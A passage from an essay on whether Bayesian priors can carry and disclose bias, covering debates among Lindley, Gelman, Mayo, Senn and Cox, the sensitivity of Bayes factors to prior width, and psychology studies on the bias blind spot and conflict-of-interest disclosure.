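The same post quotes Henry Kyburg, a philosopher who wrote a book on subjective probability but sided with the frequentists. Kyburg called such priors "perniciously subjective" because he could be wrong about his own prior only by making a logical mistake, yet the prior would affect his conclusions, and nobody could correct it "by criticism or further evidence". Updating by Bayes' theorem does not count as correction here, because it starts from the prior.

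Lindley's practice allowed for mistaken priors more than his slogan did. In *The philosophy of statistics* (2000), he wrote that a probability model, in which he included the prior, describes "neither you nor the world" but a relationship between them. He wanted people to judge an inference by its predictions, since a doctor eventually sees whether a patient recovers but never sees a drug's average effect. According to Mayo's post, he said in 1971 that he would modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior. He could have described this as restoring coherence between the prior and his other judgements, but someone who changes a prior because its consequences are unacceptable is still treating it as something that can be wrong.

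Draper (2006), himself a Bayesian, thought in *Coherence and calibration* that coherence was not enough. A coherent prior can fit the world badly, and its answers will then be poor. As a consultant who hoped for repeat business, Draper also had to track how often his answers were right, and he noted that meteorologists who keep getting the rain wrong soon lose their audience or their jobs.

### The prior as part of the model

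Gelman thinks a prior need not be anybody's belief. In his post *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently "subjective"*, he argues that the choice of a logistic regression is at least as subjective as a prior based on background information. A logistic regression is a standard formula relating a yes-or-no outcome, such as recovery, to quantities such as age and dose. In its simplest form, it assumes that each extra milligram multiplies the odds of recovery by the same factor, whatever the dose. Critics of this assumption don't treat it as an admission of bias; they say that the benefit probably levels off at high doses, and they check the data.

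Gelman wants people to treat priors like the rest of the model. He and Hennig point out that analysts often estimate priors from observed frequencies, so a prior need not be more subjective than the model's other parts.

Mayo pressed him on this in the comments under her post. He described fitting a placeholder model and checking whether the results make sense. If some don't, he said, the analyst must have information that the model lacks, and should add it to the prior or the likelihood. Mayo asked how he would know which of the two was wrong. She also denied that priors and likelihoods are equally testable. She could vary the known percentage of white balls in an urn and watch the frequencies of her draws change, but she saw nothing so concrete in a model of someone's uncertainty.

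Mayo is right about urns, but a medical researcher who assumes a constant effect per milligram isn't drawing from an urn either. Ann's record of earlier treatments is at least as easy to inspect as that assumption. Mayo's contrast is strongest for priors that rest only on a person's feeling.

### Can data count against a degree of belief?

Gelman's routine breaks the rules of strict subjectivism, under which a person may change a probability only by applying Bayes' theorem. Stephen Senn, a statistician who commented on Mayo's post, thought that replacing a prior was illegitimate because a prior works like data already in hand, and no statistical procedure lets people change their data. He also worried that an analyst who keeps a placeholder prior because it looks fine, but would have replaced it if it had looked bad, will understate the uncertainty in the results, because the calculation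 assumes the analyst would have kept the prior regardless.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Gelman and Hennig criticize subjectivism on the ground that strictly subjective priors cannot be falsified, since people must fix them before seeing the data and may not adjust them afterwards. They give the example of someone who judges beforehand that the order of a series of 0s and 1s does not matter, as with tosses of one coin. The data are then twenty 0s, twenty 1s and ten more 0s. The order clearly matters, but a coherent subjectivist who was certain that it didn't cannot drop the assumption.

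That certainty makes a large difference. In one rival model, each digit differs from the one before with an unknown probability, which has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. This model gives the exact series a probability of 1 in 117,600, while the coin model, with a uniform prior on the chance of a 1, gives it about 1 in 2.4 million billion. The Bayes factor for the rival is therefore about 20 billion. Someone who had given the rival a prior probability of one in a million would now be almost sure of it, but someone who had given it zero would still give it zero. Strict subjectivism therefore allows people to learn that they were wrong only in ways they had considered possible beforehand.

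Lindley discussed a similar series and took a relaxed view. If he noticed long runs, he would ask whether there was a reason for each digit to depend on the last, and then what he would have thought of that possibility without the data. If the 1s had appeared only at prime-numbered places, he would have found no reason and put it down to an extraordinary coincidence. This is sensible, but people must honestly reconstruct what they would have thought. The statistician David Cox, also quoted in Mayo's post, warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible after the event.

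Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied to Gelman and Hennig on Bayesian Spectacles, a blog about Bayesian methods. In *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, they treat a prior as a bet on the possible values of a quantity, which people can settle by looking at the data. Their example is an experiment that Emily Rosa designed at age nine. Practitioners of Therapeutic Touch say they can feel a "human energy field" above a patient's skin. Fifteen of them put their hands through a screen, and on each trial Emily held her hand over one of theirs, chosen by coin toss. They named the correct hand in 70 of 150 trials, slightly fewer than the 75 expected from guessing.

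Gronau and Wagenmakers imagined three people who reject the hypothesis that the practitioners are guessing, and gave each a sincere prior for the practitioners' success rate. They then compared each person with a sceptic who puts the rate at exactly one half.

| Who | Prior for the success rate | Bayes factor in favour of the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor from Mars | Every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely | 7.1 |
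| A cautious believer | Above one half, mostly close to it | 5.0 |
| An optimistic believer | Above one half, most likely around three quarters | 26.2 |

The Martian's even prior makes all 151 possible scores, from 0 to 150, equally likely, so it gives 70 a probability of 1/151, or about 0.0066. Pure guessing gives exactly 70 a probability of about 0.047, seven times as much. Dividing the cautious believer's row by the optimist's shows that the cautious prior gave the result about 5.3 times the probability that the optimist's did. A reader who began by thinking the two equally credible should now give the cautious one a probability of 0.84.

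This shows that outsiders can use data to criticise a sincere prior. The optimist reported the prior honestly but predicted poorly. By the test above, that prior was working as an assumption. The comparison does not help the lone subjectivist with the series of 0s and 1s because, as Gronau and Wagenmakers say, it needs several people, or one person willing to entertain several priors.

The criticism has limits. A prior can predict badly through bad luck, and a Bayes factor only ranks it against the alternatives somebody has proposed. Lindley thought the same of models in general, and compared rejecting one without a better rival to refusing to vote because no candidate is good enough. Gronau and Wagenmakers also accept the statistician Christian Robert's point that the Bayes factor between two spread-out priors levels off as data accumulate, so even endless data would not make the case against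 the worse one overwhelming. They also agree with him that nobody should pick the winning prior and then use it to analyse the same data.

*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) requires every ingredient of a statistical method to be falsifiable, and expects Bayesians to object because "they do not want to check priors". That fits Lindley's slogan but is a poor description of Bayesians in general. Robert, a prominent Bayesian, wrote in Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, that analysts should be critical of everything they put into a model, including priors, and revise what does not suit the data.

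### Checking a prior before the data arrive

Part of Senn's complaint no longer applies if the analyst checks the prior before seeing any results. I. J. Good, a British Bayesian, suggested doing this by imagining all the results one might get and choosing a prior one would still accept whichever occurred. A prior predictive check does something similar by computer.

In one of Gelman's examples, you step on a bathroom scale whose readings are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. You give your true weight a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10,000 kg.

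To run the check, an analyst draws a value at random from the prior, say 11,800 kg, and adds a random error of the scale's usual size to simulate a reading, say 11,799.9 kg. After repeating this a few thousand times, the analyst compares the simulated readings with what is possible. Half of them will be below zero. More than a quarter will be above 6,000 kg, roughly the weight of a bull elephant. Only about one in a hundred will fall between 0 and 250 kg, where nearly all human weights lie.

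Suppose someone estimates their weight using a normal prior with a mean of 0 kg and a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody believes this about their own weight, so the prior cannot be a report of belief, but it still gives an excellent estimate. If the scale reads 70 kg, the posterior mean is about seven millionths of a gram below 70 kg. A believable prior, with a mean of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 20 kg, would move the estimate up by about an eighth of a gram. Both shifts are trivial beside the scale's error of 100 grams.

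The prior is there because Bayes' theorem requires one to calculate a posterior. This prior is so spread out that it is practically flat across the few hundred grams that matter after the reading, so the posterior depends almost entirely on the scale. If choosing this prior expresses any judgement, it is that the scale is accurate enough for the prior not to matter.

The same prior would be a bad choice for other purposes. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, point out that making a very wide prior ten times wider can leave an estimate unchanged while cutting the probability of the data about tenfold. A Bayes factor comparing "I weigh exactly 70 kg" with "I weigh something else" would therefore be affected by the probability the prior gives to elephant-sized weights.

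Their main example shows that a vague prior can distort even an estimate. A 2007 paper reported that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive respondents than among the children of other respondents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior on the true difference, the posterior probability that attractive parents have more girls is 99.2 per cent, and the best estimate is the full 8 points.

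A prior predictive check would have given a warning. If the prior is flat over every possible difference, about 98 per cent of the simulated populations have a gap of more than one percentage point between attractive parents and others in the share of girls among their births. In reality, that share stays close to 48.5 per cent and differs between groups of parents by around half a point or less, except where there is selective abortion, infanticide or extreme poverty and famine. Gelman and colleagues therefore suggest a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which reduces the best estimate from 8 points to 0.007.

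The flat prior made large differences much more probable than the record of human births allows, even though it seemed neutral. A critic can point this out without knowing the researcher's motives. This prior fails the check, as the bathroom-scale prior does, but here the failure matters because the survey data are far too weak to correct it. For this reason, Gelman and colleagues hold that nobody can judge a prior without considering the data it will be combined with.

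### Models with thousands of unknowns

Someone using a bathroom scale could easily write down an honest prior for their weight. Ya'acov Ritov, a statistician at the University of Michigan, argues in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* that analysts often cannot do this when a model has very many unknowns. He accepts that good Bayesian procedures usually exist for these problems, but he thinks statisticians find them by working out which estimate performs well and then building a prior that produces it. Such a prior does not represent the analyst's beliefs.

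One of his examples is a survey. An analyst wants the average, over 100,000 people, of each person's chance of answering yes to a question, so there are 100,000 unknowns. She has answers from only some of these people. Each person had a known chance of selection, which somebody else had set to keep down the cost of a different survey. She sees no reason why a person's chance of selection should be related to the answer, so in her prior the two are unrelated. The selection chances then drop out of her calculation, and her estimate is practically the plain average of the answers she has.

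A numerical example illustrates Ritov's general argument. Suppose that half the people had a 0.9 chance of selection and half had 0.1, and that, unknown to the analyst, 50 per cent of the first half would say yes and 48 per cent of the second. The true average is 49 per cent, but about 45,000 of her 50,000 answers come from the first half, so she gets about 49.8 per cent. Her random error is only about 0.2 percentage points, so she will be confident of a figure that is 0.8 points too high. A frequentist can use the Horvitz–Thompson method, which weights each answer by the inverse of that person's chance of selection. Its estimate centres on 49 per cent, with a larger random error of about 0.4 points.

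The analyst's prior committed her to more than she realised. If she treats the 100,000 chances as independent draws from one distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the averages of the two halves should differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, and a gap of 2 points is practically impossible. Her prior therefore made her almost certain that selection and answers were unconnected, when she meant only that she knew of no connection.

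With two groups, she could easily fix this by giving each its own unknown average, which she might honestly believe in. Ritov's argument is stronger when the selection chances take many different values, some of them tiny. To match the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, her prior must then let people's answers depend on their selection chances in any way and to any degree. He thinks she could honestly allow for a weak connection, but not for one as strong as the method needs, so a prior that allows for it would give her a good estimate without representing her beliefs.

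He adds that the most useful priors often depend on things that should not affect anyone's beliefs. In a regression with more possible explanatory factors than observations, a prior that performs well may depend on the sample size, but learning the sample size is no reason to change one's mind about which factors matter. Different questions about the same data can also require different priors, even though the analyst's opinions have not changed.

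Lindley admitted that there were "very real, and largely unexplored, problems" in forming priors for many unknowns at once. He compared them to the difficulty of measuring some of the quantities in Newton's laws, which led physicists to improve their measurements rather than abandon the laws. That is a reasonable answer if the analyst has beliefs that are merely hard to write down, but it does not help when the prior has to change with the question.

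### What a reader learns about the analyst

Silver's recommendation assumes that a prior belongs to the person who states it. On that assumption, the bathroom-scale user would be stating a belief that a person's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and the survey analyst who adopts the repaired prior would be admitting to a suspicion she does not have. A knowledgeable reader could infer that the user trusted the scale and that the analyst knew which estimates work well in surveys. These are technical judgments, and neither person has disclosed a bias or even an opinion about the quantity in question.

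A prior discloses an analyst's view only if the analyst chose it to express that view, and a reader cannot tell this from the number or the curve alone. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the sex ratio might come from a careful reading of birth records or from a software setting. If the analyst says it comes from birth records, a critic can check the records. If it is a software setting, the critic can check whether it suits the data without questioning the analyst's sincerity.

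Robert doubted that most users of statistics could give such an account, since many are unaware of their assumptions or unapologetic about them. He noted that even if a rule required them to disclose everything, they would reveal only the choices they had made consciously. The researcher who used a flat prior for the sex ratio could have declared it in full and sincerely believed it was neutral.

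## If a prior carries bias, should it be combined with the data?

Analysts have usually combined a prior with the data before a reader asks where the prior came from. Mayo's second query was whether they should do this when the prior carries a bias. In *Objectivity and Auditing*, she developed this query into an argument about what it means to take account of a bias.

### Mayo's argument

Mayo would keep a prior that expresses a bias apart from the data. She thinks people use the phrase "take account of" for incompatible things. Researchers can take account of a bias by keeping it from influencing the conclusion, for example by letting a coin decide which patients get a drug. If they cannot do that, they can describe the bias in the report so that readers can allow for it. Combining the bias with the data as a prior instead lets it influence the conclusion, and nobody can tell from the posterior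 alone how much.

Mayo's example is a journalist who writes about genetically modified (GM) food and believes that people exaggerate its risks. Mayo gives no figures, but suppose the journalist gives a probability of 0.05 to the claim that a GM crop causes allergies, and the studies she reviews have a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of the claim. Her prior odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, a posterior of 0.24. Readers who see only the 0.24 will probably feel reassured, although the studies multiplied the odds of harm by six. If she reports the Bayes factor separately, a reader who started at even odds can work out a posterior of 0.86.

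Mayo doubts that publishing the prior next to the posterior would be enough. Lay readers find priors complicated, and if they distrust the journalist's prior, they have little reason to trust her likelihoods. The journalist's belief may also have affected which studies she used. Suppose she read two independent studies, each with a Bayes factor of 6, and left one out. Together they give a Bayes factor of 36, but a reader who removes her prior from the posterior still gets only 6.

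Researchers can be confused about priors too. In a comment on one of Gelman's blog posts, O'Rourke described a biologist who was thrilled that a prior contained everything known about how the body processes a certain substance. The biologist had already written up the findings when O'Rourke asked to see the prior, which carried about as much information as one observed patient who had survived for 16 months.

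### A formal place for a bias

In Mayo's August 2013 quiz on the Error Statistics blog, the answer she wanted was to block a distorting factor's influence, "or at least be aware of" it. Silver could accept that wording, since he recommended priors as a way of making people aware of their biases. Mayo's examples of distorting factors also included limited information, and a prior based on earlier studies helps with that by supplying more. The quiz is therefore a good argument against giving prejudice a formal place in the analysis, but a poor one against including background information.

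Corey's reply, that a formal place can itself be a precaution, has a counterpart in epidemiology. Greenland, in *Should a Meta-Analyst Want the Likelihood or the Posterior from Each Study?*, argues that epidemiologists need priors for how much each study's design has distorted its result. Suppose a study finds that coffee drinkers have blood pressure 3 points higher than other people, with a standard error of 1, so the estimate is three standard errors from zero. The study did not record who smoked. An epidemiologist judges from other research that this may have shifted the estimate by a point or two in either direction, and gives the shift a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The total standard deviation is then √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, which puts the estimate only 1.7 standard deviations from zero.

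The epidemiologist has included the bias formally in her analysis and reached a more cautious conclusion as a result. But this bias is a flaw in a study, and she can judge its likely size from other research. Mayo's answer to Corey was about a researcher who hopes to make money from a drug, and Mayo would prohibit such a researcher from dropping unwelcome results. Mayo is surely right about a trial that nobody has run yet, because no prior can bring back results that a researcher has left out. For the coffee study, it is too late to record who smoked, and a prior for the shift may be the best precaution left.

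### Fisher's rule and Cox's surgeons

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who created much of the theory of experimental design, thought that researchers should use all sorts of prior information when they design an experiment and none of it when they analyse the results. David Cox described this view in a 2011 conversation, part of which Mayo (2012) reprinted in *How should “prior information” enter in statistical inference?*

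For example, a researcher comparing two kinds of wheat may believe that neighbouring plots have similar soil. She can pair neighbouring plots, toss a coin to decide which plot in each pair gets which wheat, and compare the yields within pairs. If she is wrong about the soil, then, as Cox put it, "you just got an inefficient design". The comparison will be less precise than she hoped but still valid, because the coin tosses did not depend on her belief.

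Fisher's rule may be stricter than its purpose requires. Corey pointed out in a comment on Mayo's post that statisticians have "luckiness" procedures, which use prior information in the analysis and remain valid even if that information is totally wrong. Wrong information makes the procedure less powerful, much as a poor design would.

Cox warned about a group of surgeons who are convinced, "maybe to probability 0.99", that an operation works. He thought it very dangerous to count their conviction as evidence without asking where the 0.99 came from. Suppose a trial's results are then ten times as probable if the operation is useless as if it works. The surgeons' odds that it works fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, so their posterior is still 0.91, and patients who heard only that figure would think the trial had gone well.

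Cox agreed with Mayo that scientists should use what is already known, and said that it goes into asking the question and building the model. In a comment under Gelman's *Ethics and the Statistical Use of Prior Information*, Mayo explained that by "prior information" Cox had meant beliefs and hunches for which nobody gives evidence. On that reading, surgeons whose 0.99 rests on several hundred recorded operations have more than an opinion, and they can publish the records for others to combine with the trial.

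But Cox also said that scientists who report to the public or to a government department "should absolutely not use prior information", because people hold strong and conflicting opinions about subjects such as education and crime. Gelman disagreed.

### Background information stronger than the data

Gelman doubted that Cox would believe this statement literally. Gelman was then reconstructing past climates from tree rings, a politically controversial problem, and nobody would accept raw measurements of wood as a record of temperature without prior knowledge of how trees grow. He guessed that Cox would allow such knowledge about the measurements but would rather not mix in outside estimates of the temperatures. Gelman called this position tenable and said he had often worked that way himself.

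He thought it failed for the survey of attractive parents and their daughters. Gelman calculated that if the true difference is below 1 percentage point, as the record of births suggests, a statistically significant result from this survey has over a 40 per cent chance of pointing in the wrong direction and will overstate the difference about tenfold. Someone who follows Fisher's rule reports 8 points, which is a fair summary of the survey. But the researcher wanted to learn about parents in general, and the research on births is much better evidence about them.

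Cox had contrasted extracting information from the data with a personal theory of what to believe. Gelman placed his own work between the two and called it inference for the population. He argued that it is no more personal than what a census bureau does when it learns about a country from a sample.

Gelman's *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) re-examines a claim that attractive parents have more girls, correcting for the original researcher's choice of the most striking of several comparisons. The corrected p-value is about 0.2, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up a fifth of the time if there were no true difference. The probability that attractive parents have more girls is then 90 per cent with a flat prior and about 60 per cent with a prior based on the record of births. The prior based on births weakened the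 claim, as a precaution against bias should.

A commenter called Dan objected that using priors to decide how much weight evidence deserves is "confirmation bias, pure & simple". He preferred to ask how much the survey favours one believable difference over another. With an estimate of 8 points and a standard error of 6, the data are only about 1.1 times as probable if the true difference is 1 point as if it is half a point, so nobody has reason to change their mind. Dan reached Gelman's practical conclusion without a prior for either hypothesis, but he needed background information to choose 1 point and half a point for the comparison. If he had compared 8 points with zero, the ratio would have been about 2.4.

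Another commenter, under Mayo's post *Background Knowledge*, described a case that involves no prejudice. You stand on a bridge that would collapse under anyone heavier than 135 pounds, and it holds. You then weigh yourself on a scale whose random errors have a known standard deviation of 2 pounds, and it reads 137. If you treat all weights below 135 as equally likely before the weighing, the posterior mean is about 134. A frequentist could also rule out weights above 135, so using the information from the bridge doesn't strictly require a prior, but it would be perverse to leave it out of the analysis.

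Mayo sensibly replies that how believable a claim is and how well an experiment has tested it are different questions. In *Deconstructing Andrew Gelman*, she discusses BICEP2, an experiment that seemed to have detected signs of gravitational waves until critics suggested that the signal might be dust. Physicists already had excellent indirect evidence that gravitational waves exist. She argued that using that evidence to judge BICEP2 misses the point of the criticism, which was about whether the experiment could distinguish waves from dust. A Bayesian can respect this distinction by reporting both a Bayes factor near 1 and a posterior near 1.

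### Dividing out a prior

Gelman doesn't want other people's priors mixed into their results. In *A Bayesian wants everybody else to be non-Bayesian* (2005), he wrote that if everybody came to him with posteriors, he would have to "divide away their prior distributions" before starting his own analysis. He compared this to a trial, where the judge wants to hear what the witnesses saw, not what they inferred.

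The division is Bayes' theorem in reverse:

Bayes factor = posterior odds / prior odds.

In the first treatment example, the posterior of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, and the prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 recovers the Bayes factor of 6. Without the prior, a reader cannot recover the Bayes factor, because the same 0.6 could come from a prior of 0.5 and a Bayes factor of 1.5, or from a prior of 0.9 and a Bayes factor of 1/6, in which case the data counted against the treatment.

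A commenter under *Deconstructing Andrew Gelman* gave a practical use for this. An American study reports how many of the people who test positive for a disease really have it, and a researcher wants the figure for China, where the disease may be more or less common. Suppose one American in ten has the disease, and two thirds of those who test positive have it. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the posterior odds are 2 to 1, so a positive test has a Bayes factor of 18. If only one person in a hundred has the disease in China, the odds after a positive test are 18 to 99, so only about 15 per cent of those who test positive have it.

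Greenland adds that a reviewer who combines other people's posteriors may count the same study twice. Suppose a researcher started with a probability of 0.04, and an earlier trial with a Bayes factor of 6 raised it to 0.2. She used 0.2 as the prior for her own trial, which also had a Bayes factor of 6 and raised the probability to 0.6. A reviewer who combines her 0.6 with the earlier trial multiplies the odds by that trial's Bayes factor a second time and gets a probability of 0.9.

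People can also work backwards to the prior. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* quotes Senn's argument that, as a mathematical exercise, computing a client's posterior from a prior is no better than showing the client the data, asking for a posterior and calculating the prior from that. He called this backward calculation "downdating". A researcher who wants to announce a posterior of 0.9 and knows that the Bayes factor is 6 can use it to find that a prior of 0.6 will produce that result. Readers can protect themselves by dividing out the stated prior, which gives 6 whatever prior the researcher invented.

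Mayo pointed out that Gelman often argues the prior is not special compared with the rest of a model, yet it was the only part he wanted to divide away. Gelman answered that he had expressed himself badly. He said that researchers also choose the likelihood, and that ideally they would publish their data, how they collected them, and their whole model with a justification for each step.

### The prior inside the Bayes factor

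Dividing out the prior odds removes the prior completely in the example because each hypothesis has a single likelihood, 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.1 if it does not. In practice, "the treatment works" covers effects of many sizes, and the data have a different probability under each. To get one likelihood for the whole hypothesis, a Bayesian averages these probabilities, weighting each by the prior probability of that effect size. The Bayes factor then depends on this second prior, and dividing out the prior odds does not remove it.

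Suppose a researcher has 100 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and wants to know whether its mean, the effect, is zero. The observations average 0.25, and the standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the average is z = 2.5 standard errors from zero. If there is an effect, the researcher gives its size a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation t. With no effect, the average of 100 observations varies around zero with a variance of 1/100. With an effect, the variance is t² + 1/100, because the size of the effect is uncertain too. Dividing the second probability density at 0.25 by the first gives

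Bayes factor for an effect = (1 + 100t²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × 100t²/(1 + 100t²)].

As t grows, the exponential term rises towards about 23, because a wider prior is more compatible with an effect as large as the one observed. The term in front shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, because a wider prior also gives more probability to huge effects that the data rule out.

| Standard deviation t of the prior for the effect | Range holding 95 per cent of the prior | Bayes factor for an effect | Posterior for an effect, from even odds |
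|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 5.4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | −2 to 2 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 10 | −20 to 20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

All three analysts have the same data and the same prior odds. The first finds moderate evidence for an effect, and the third finds evidence of similar strength against one. If there is an effect, the second and third analysts' estimates of its size are almost identical, at 0.248 and 0.250. As with the bathroom scale, a very wide prior hardly affects the estimate, but here it determines the result of the test.

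Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, inverts the same formula to give a Bayes factor in favour of no effect. He proves that every result in this model that is significant at the 5 per cent level has a flip point, a value of t beyond which the Bayes factor favours no effect. For these data, the flip point is 2.26. He concludes that Bayes factors mix the data and the prior inseparably, and that analysts with different but defensible priors can reach opposite conclusions.

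Some of his examples are less alarming than they sound. With 50 observations and z = 2, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is 0.83 at t = 0.8 and 1.47 at t = 1.5, but analysts using either value should say that the data hardly discriminate between the hypotheses. In his imagined trial with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, the factor ranges from 0.62 at t = 0.05 to about 21 at t = 2. An analyst who sets t at 2 expects effects of around two standard deviations, roughly the difference in height between men and women, and few medical treatments have effects that large. Background information can often rule out the least plausible values of t, though it seldom narrows the choice to one.

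A larger sample does not remove the Bayes factor's dependence on the width of the prior. Lindley published a version of this problem in 1957, and the British statistician Maurice Bartlett quickly noted that Lindley had neglected the width. In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the physicist Cousins explains that the Bayes factor stays proportional to the width (or to its inverse, depending on which hypothesis is on top) as observations accumulate. Analysts who choose t = 1 and t = 10 will therefore still get Bayes factors that differ about tenfold, although a real effect will eventually make both so large that the difference hardly matters. Cousins thinks people find this surprising partly because textbooks introduce the Bayes factor as the number that changes the prior odds, as if only those odds were subjective.

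*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares several versions of the conversation with a baseline. For one version, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 4.56 with a prior standard deviation of 10, 9.11 with 20 and 17.70 with 40. Each doubling of the prior's width nearly doubled the apparent evidence, but its direction stayed the same. Readers can check this because the study reports all three factors.

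An analyst can hide a bias more easily in the width of the prior than in the odds. The man with shares in a competitor could choose a width of t = 10, describe it as keeping an open mind, state even odds and arrive at a posterior of 0.19 for the treatment. Readers who divided out his odds would get a Bayes factor of 0.23 and conclude that the data counted against the treatment. They could not detect the problem from his stated odds, and an analyst who chose t = 10 out of a sincere wish to be neutral would mislead them just as much. A later dispute over experiments on precognition was partly about this choice of width.

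### How much of the objection survives

Mayo is right about posteriors that authors publish without their priors, and Gelman agrees, though he disagrees with her about much else. She is also right that a wish should not enter the calculation. John Byrd, who works in biological anthropology and forensics, gave a less obvious example under *Background Knowledge*, one that doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. He complained that people in his field combine measurements of a skeleton with speculative figures about the population it came from, and so obscure what the measurements indicate.

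Mayo's objection is much weaker against a prior that rests on good evidence about the question, as in the sex-ratio survey. The survey's own result is worth reporting, but anyone who wants to know about parents in general has to combine it with what is known about births. Doing this openly is better than giving readers only the survey's 8 points. An analyst who states the prior along with the posterior and the Bayes factor has both reported the prior separately and combined it with the data, so her alternatives do not exclude each other.

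Her demand for separation is harder to meet with a Bayes factor, because the factor depends on t and so is not the "data alone" that she wanted the journalist's readers to see. In the example of 100 observations, the average of 0.25 and the standard error of 0.1 would be more useful to them, since anyone can use those two numbers to compute a Bayes factor for any value of t. Authors can also publish the factor for a range of priors, as *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) proposes, and *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that reporting guidelines regularly ask for something similar.

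Even an estimate depends on choices that work like priors. Greenland points out that a researcher who leaves a factor out of a model in effect gives its influence a prior concentrated entirely on zero. The coffee study does this with smoking if its analysis doesn't account for it. Greenland quotes Senn's conclusion that where people disagree about the model, "in practice all that may be left is the communication of data".

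Mayo's journalist would then have to give her readers all the studies she found, including the unwelcome ones, with the estimated risk and standard error from each. She could add her 0.05 and the range of risks she thought plausible, and readers could replace both with their own. They would still be relying on her to have recognised her leaning and stated it honestly as a number.

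## Can people state their own biases as probabilities?

A journalist who gives a probability of 0.05 to the claim that a GM crop causes allergies has stated a belief. To state her bias as well, she would have to know how far it had moved that belief, perhaps from 0.15 to 0.05, and be willing to say so. Mayo's first question was what evidence there is that biased people can and will do this. Psychologists have mostly tested the necessary abilities separately.

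### Bias in oneself and in others

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the neutral words "effect" and "tendency". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated how strongly they showed each bias and how strongly the average American did. They rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75.

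Stanford students may have some reason to think that they judge better than the average American, so a year later 30 students on the same course compared themselves with their classmates instead. They rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap than before, and the difference was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. They also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own work will take). People usually find out that they have these failings, and the students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on them, though the difference could be chance.

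A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport showed the same pattern. They thought themselves less prone than other travellers to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and about equally prone to biases that people do notice. But most of the seldom-noticed biases were also the more embarrassing ones, so the survey couldn't separate failing to see a bias from not wanting to admit it, and Mayo had asked about both.

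Pronin and colleagues came closer to her question by asking people about a bias they had probably just shown. They had 91 students compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and said how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought the measures would rate them lower. Most of the others said their own ratings were accurate, and some said they had been too modest. Some of them were presumably right, since roughly half of any group is above the middle. But if the 91 were typical Stanford students, more than 30 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and the 19 who said they had were not necessarily among them.

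The last experiment is weaker evidence. Twenty pairs of students took a sham test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. The students in those pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 7). Most of the difference came from the students with high scores, and it was not significant when the question was about a "self-protective" tendency.

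Later work supports the general finding. Pronin (2006) reviewed the research and called the tendency broad and pervasive. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, studied how much it varies from person to person. According to Carnegie Mellon University, only one of 661 adults in their research said they were more biased than the average person. Professionals seem to show the tendency too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a study of disclosure, cites a survey in which doctors considered drug company gifts less influential than patients did.

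These studies asked people to rate themselves on scales, not to state a prior. The difference matters because the journalist, like the man with the shares, could honestly report a belief without noticing what had shaped it. But on this evidence, she probably couldn't tell readers how much to discount that belief for bias.

Readers may not judge her bias much better than she does. Pronin and colleagues think that people often see too much bias in others, because they assume that they themselves see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be biased. A reader who disagrees with the 0.05 is therefore likely to attribute too much of it to prejudice.

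### Advisers who disclose an interest

Even a rough admission of bias might be useful if listeners could correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether they could, using jars of coins.

The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators. The six jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

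In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator was informed of this in a note. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in one of these groups did not know this, while those in the other read about it in large type just below the suggestion. All advisers also wrote down a private estimate and could earn a bonus if it was accurate, which gave them a reason to make that estimate sincerely.

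| Average | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

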